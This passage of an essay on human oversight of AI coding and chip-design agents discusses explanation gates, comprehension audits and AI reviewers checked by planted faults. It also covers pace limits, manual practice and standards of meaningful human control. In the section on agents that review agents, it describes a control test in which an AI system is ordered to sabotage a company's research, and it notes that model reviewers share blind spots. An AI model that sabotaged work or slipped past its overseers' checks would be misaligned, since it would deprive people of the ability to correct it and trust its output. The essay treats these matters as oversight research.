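One remedy is to require fewer approvals and consider each more carefully. At the pace of the company He and colleagues studied, a hundred developers would produce about 4,400 pull requests a month. A leading-edge chip project may reach tape-out once every two or three years. Nobody can think hard about 4,400 approvals, but a company can easily give several people a month to decide on one tape-out.

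Engineers at chip companies already formally sign off every layout, yet only 5 percent of Siemens' survey respondents reported that their first silicon was good enough for production. Sign-off is also a very late stage at which to discover a bad architecture, since rejecting it means repeating months of work. Agents could make repeating that work much cheaper, which would remove one of the main reasons people approve designs they doubt.

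In software it is harder to say which steps can't be undone. Deleting customers' records, sending money and publishing a secret key are clear examples, and the physical key that Delinea and Yubico sell is meant for such actions. An ordinary update seems reversible because a company can withdraw it. But a thousand updates that nobody has read may leave the company unable to run its product without the agent, and no single approval would have been the right moment to prevent that.

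### Making people explain the code

Sankaranarayanan tested a more demanding remedy, which he calls an explanation gate. He recruited 78 novices, who were students or recent graduates of programming courses, and gave them 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third of them worked without AI. Another third could insert Claude's code with one click. The rest also had Claude, but they had to explain how a block of code worked before they could insert it. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions and could try again.

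He then switched off the AI and introduced a fault into each participant's program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm a booking, so a course could appear to be booked and vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to repair it.

| Group (26 people each) | Average score of the program | Average building time | Failed to repair the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
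| No AI | 65% | 88 min | 31% |
| AI without restrictions | 92% | 48 min | 77% |
| AI with the explanation gate | 89% | 65 min | 39% |

The gate halved the failure rate and left the quality of the programs about the same. It added 16 minutes, or a third, to building time, and 72 percent of its users at first called it annoying or an obstacle. The six people with unrestricted AI who repaired the fault had asked the model for explanations about four times each, while those who failed had hardly asked at all.

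The effect is probably real but may well be smaller than it looks. With 26 people in a group, a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere between 14 and 63 percentage points. Users of the gate also got a hint, because they were asked how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the program stores), and the planted fault was in that part of the program. A fault somewhere else would have been a fairer test. Participants repaired the code immediately after building it, so the experiment can't show whether their understanding would have lasted a month. Experienced programmers might gain less, since they may understand the code anyway, or they might learn to write whatever satisfies the judge.

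A less demanding version would examine only a sample of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI laboratories, but a chip company could do the same. Independent experts would choose a finished piece of work and spend perhaps 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it, as in the oral examination of a thesis. The people being questioned could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. Somebody in the room would have to know the answer to each important question about the design, the code and the process, though it need not always be the same person. If nobody knew an answer, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until somebody had learned it.

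The number of audits can be quite small. If a share f of all the work would fail, and the auditors choose n pieces at random, then:

P(at least one failure found) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one case. If one piece in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore good at exposing a company where ignorance is common, but poor at finding one badly understood component in an otherwise careful company. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose work that looks risky, which should help.

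No company has reported trying such audits. They would need outside experts who know the company's systems well, and those are expensive and rare. Managers would also have to avoid punishing engineers who fail, since fear would lead engineers to memorize answers. But audits have an advantage over most other remedies because they measure whether engineers understand the design, whereas a count of approvals includes changes that reviewers approved without understanding them.

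### Parts left for people to read

People who can't read everything an agent writes can still choose what to review. In *Who is scientific code for?*, O'Brien (2026) observed scientists working with agents on their own research software and found that they invent private rules for this. One research engineer lets the agent write anything locally but commits only versions the engineer accepts, with a hand-typed message, like an entry in a laboratory notebook. A postdoctoral researcher ignores the agent's many small commits and keeps each final change minimal, so that he can later see at a glance what he decided. Another scientist reviews the specifications but never the code.

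The last case shows how such a rule can decay. One scientist keeps every analysis he has ever tried in a single script. The script is full of the agent's comments, which he doesn't read but leaves in for future agents. His reasons are recorded mainly in the chat logs. A colleague who received the script without the logs might study the comments carefully without realizing that the scientist had never read them.

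O'Brien has completed only four cases and has not measured whether the rules preserve understanding. She expects private rules to make collaboration harder, and recommends that teams agree on what is for people and what is for agents. For a company, the obvious parts to reserve for people are the architecture, the interfaces between the main parts, and the code whose failure would do the most harm. Reading a twentieth of Bun's million new lines would take one person about four weeks. It is hard to choose which code to read, because the fault may be in the other 95 percent, and to keep the unread code separate enough that it can't disturb the rest. Adrian Thompson's design is an extreme case in which such separation was impossible, because its cells affected each other without any wires between them.

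### Agents that review agents

AI reviewers have already taken over much of the reading, and some, like those in the Bun project, catch real faults. They don't get tired after 90 minutes, and a company can have ten of them read every change. But ten copies of a model don't provide ten independent opinions, since copies tend to miss the same faults.

So someone has to check the reviewers, which is the same problem as Bainbridge's broken alarm. People can do this without repeating the reviewers' work by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Green's argument implies they should for human reviewers. If the reviewers catch 45 out of 50, they probably miss at least a tenth of similar faults, and perhaps far more of the subtle kind that nobody thought to plant. Bodkin and colleagues describe a tougher version by Alan Chan and colleagues, in which a company orders an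 AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its usual oversight detects the sabotage.

A good result may no longer hold after the model is updated. Practitioners told Lyu and colleagues that a provider's update can change how an agent plans and uses its tools, even when the team using it has changed nothing. The team would have to repeat its tests after every update, and a company that buys reviewing as a service may not know when an update has happened.

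People have long used code review to learn about each other's work as well as to catch mistakes. When one AI agent reviews another's work, no person learns about the system from the review, even if it catches every mistake.

### Slower work and regular practice

A company could also limit its agents to a pace people can follow. Bainbridge argued that if an operator has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Ten engineers who each read for 90 minutes a day at 300 lines an hour can cover 4,500 lines a day. At that rate, they would need about 44 weeks to read a million lines.

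Such a limit is the most dependable way to preserve understanding and the least likely to survive competition. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company they studied began approving some changes automatically. OpenAI's team also chose to have few checks because it thought waiting would do more harm than mistakes. A limit would be easier to keep if a customer, an insurer or a regulator imposed it on everyone, or if it applied only to the dangerous parts of a product. Some researchers have suggested related rules for AI research itself, including a compulsory delay before a laboratory may use a new model to develop the next one.

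Regular manual practice reduces productivity less. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators if this isn't possible. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. An engineering team could spend half a day a week designing, debugging or repairing without AI. If agents doubled its productivity for the rest of the week, the team would still be 1.9 times as productive overall as it was before using them.

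The flight simulator results suggest practising diagnosis above all. A colleague could break a working part of the engineers' own product and have them find the fault without help. Repeated monthly, this exercise, which resembles Sankaranarayanan's repair task, would show managers whether their engineers could still take over. Drills cannot cover faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience. Few companies will find that easy to accept, since training looks most wasteful when an agent hardly ever fails.

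### What remains of the principle

Companies that disagree about human oversight often have different jobs in mind for the human. Synopsys says that people "must always be in the loop", meaning that they set limits and approve the work at important checkpoints. People can do this at almost any degree of automation because it takes little time, but they don't know what happened between the checkpoints. Synopsys also allows customers to remove checkpoints as their confidence grows, and people may then lose the power to reject the work.

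StrongDM's rules forbid people to review code, but people there still decide what the product should do and build the scenarios that test it. Roychoudhury and colleagues report similar expectations among researchers and companies, who consider manual review an unreliable safeguard. They would have engineers learn to judge whether a specification captures what users want, without becoming experts in mathematical proof. This leaves people with the part of engineering that agents can't learn from a document. But the team no longer knows about the decisions the specification left open, and it depends entirely on its checks to reveal the bad ones.

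Verkor still wants experienced architects to guide its agents, and the University of Tokyo's processor, which a researcher steered throughout, is a good example of what they can add. An architect who shapes a design from the start will probably understand its main structure without reading most of the code. This oversight is closest to the engineer's traditional role, but the agents are no longer fully autonomous, and the design can progress only as fast as the architect can think.

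The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a standard for comparing ways to keep a human in the loop in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Their first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting. The second is that its actions must be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

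Pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. The water heater fails both. Its makers wanted to prevent scalding, but the controller did so only in the situations its agent had tested, and the manager who approved it didn't understand it. A dark factory might do better if its scenarios accurately captured users' reasons and its engineers knew exactly where its software could fail. StrongDM has not published enough to show whether its engineers know this.

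The standard does not specify how much a person has to understand, so a company could claim to meet it with a single well-informed executive. A comprehension audit would make that claim testable by checking whether the people responsible can explain how the product works, why they built it that way and how it fails. A team of architects could pass without having read most of the million lines of code, but having approved every change without comment might not be enough to pass.

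All of these arrangements need experienced people, and today's architects gained their experience by writing the code and finding the bugs that agents now handle. A company can keep them in the loop until they retire. To replace them, it would have to give beginners work that an agent could do faster, and pay for the extra time.
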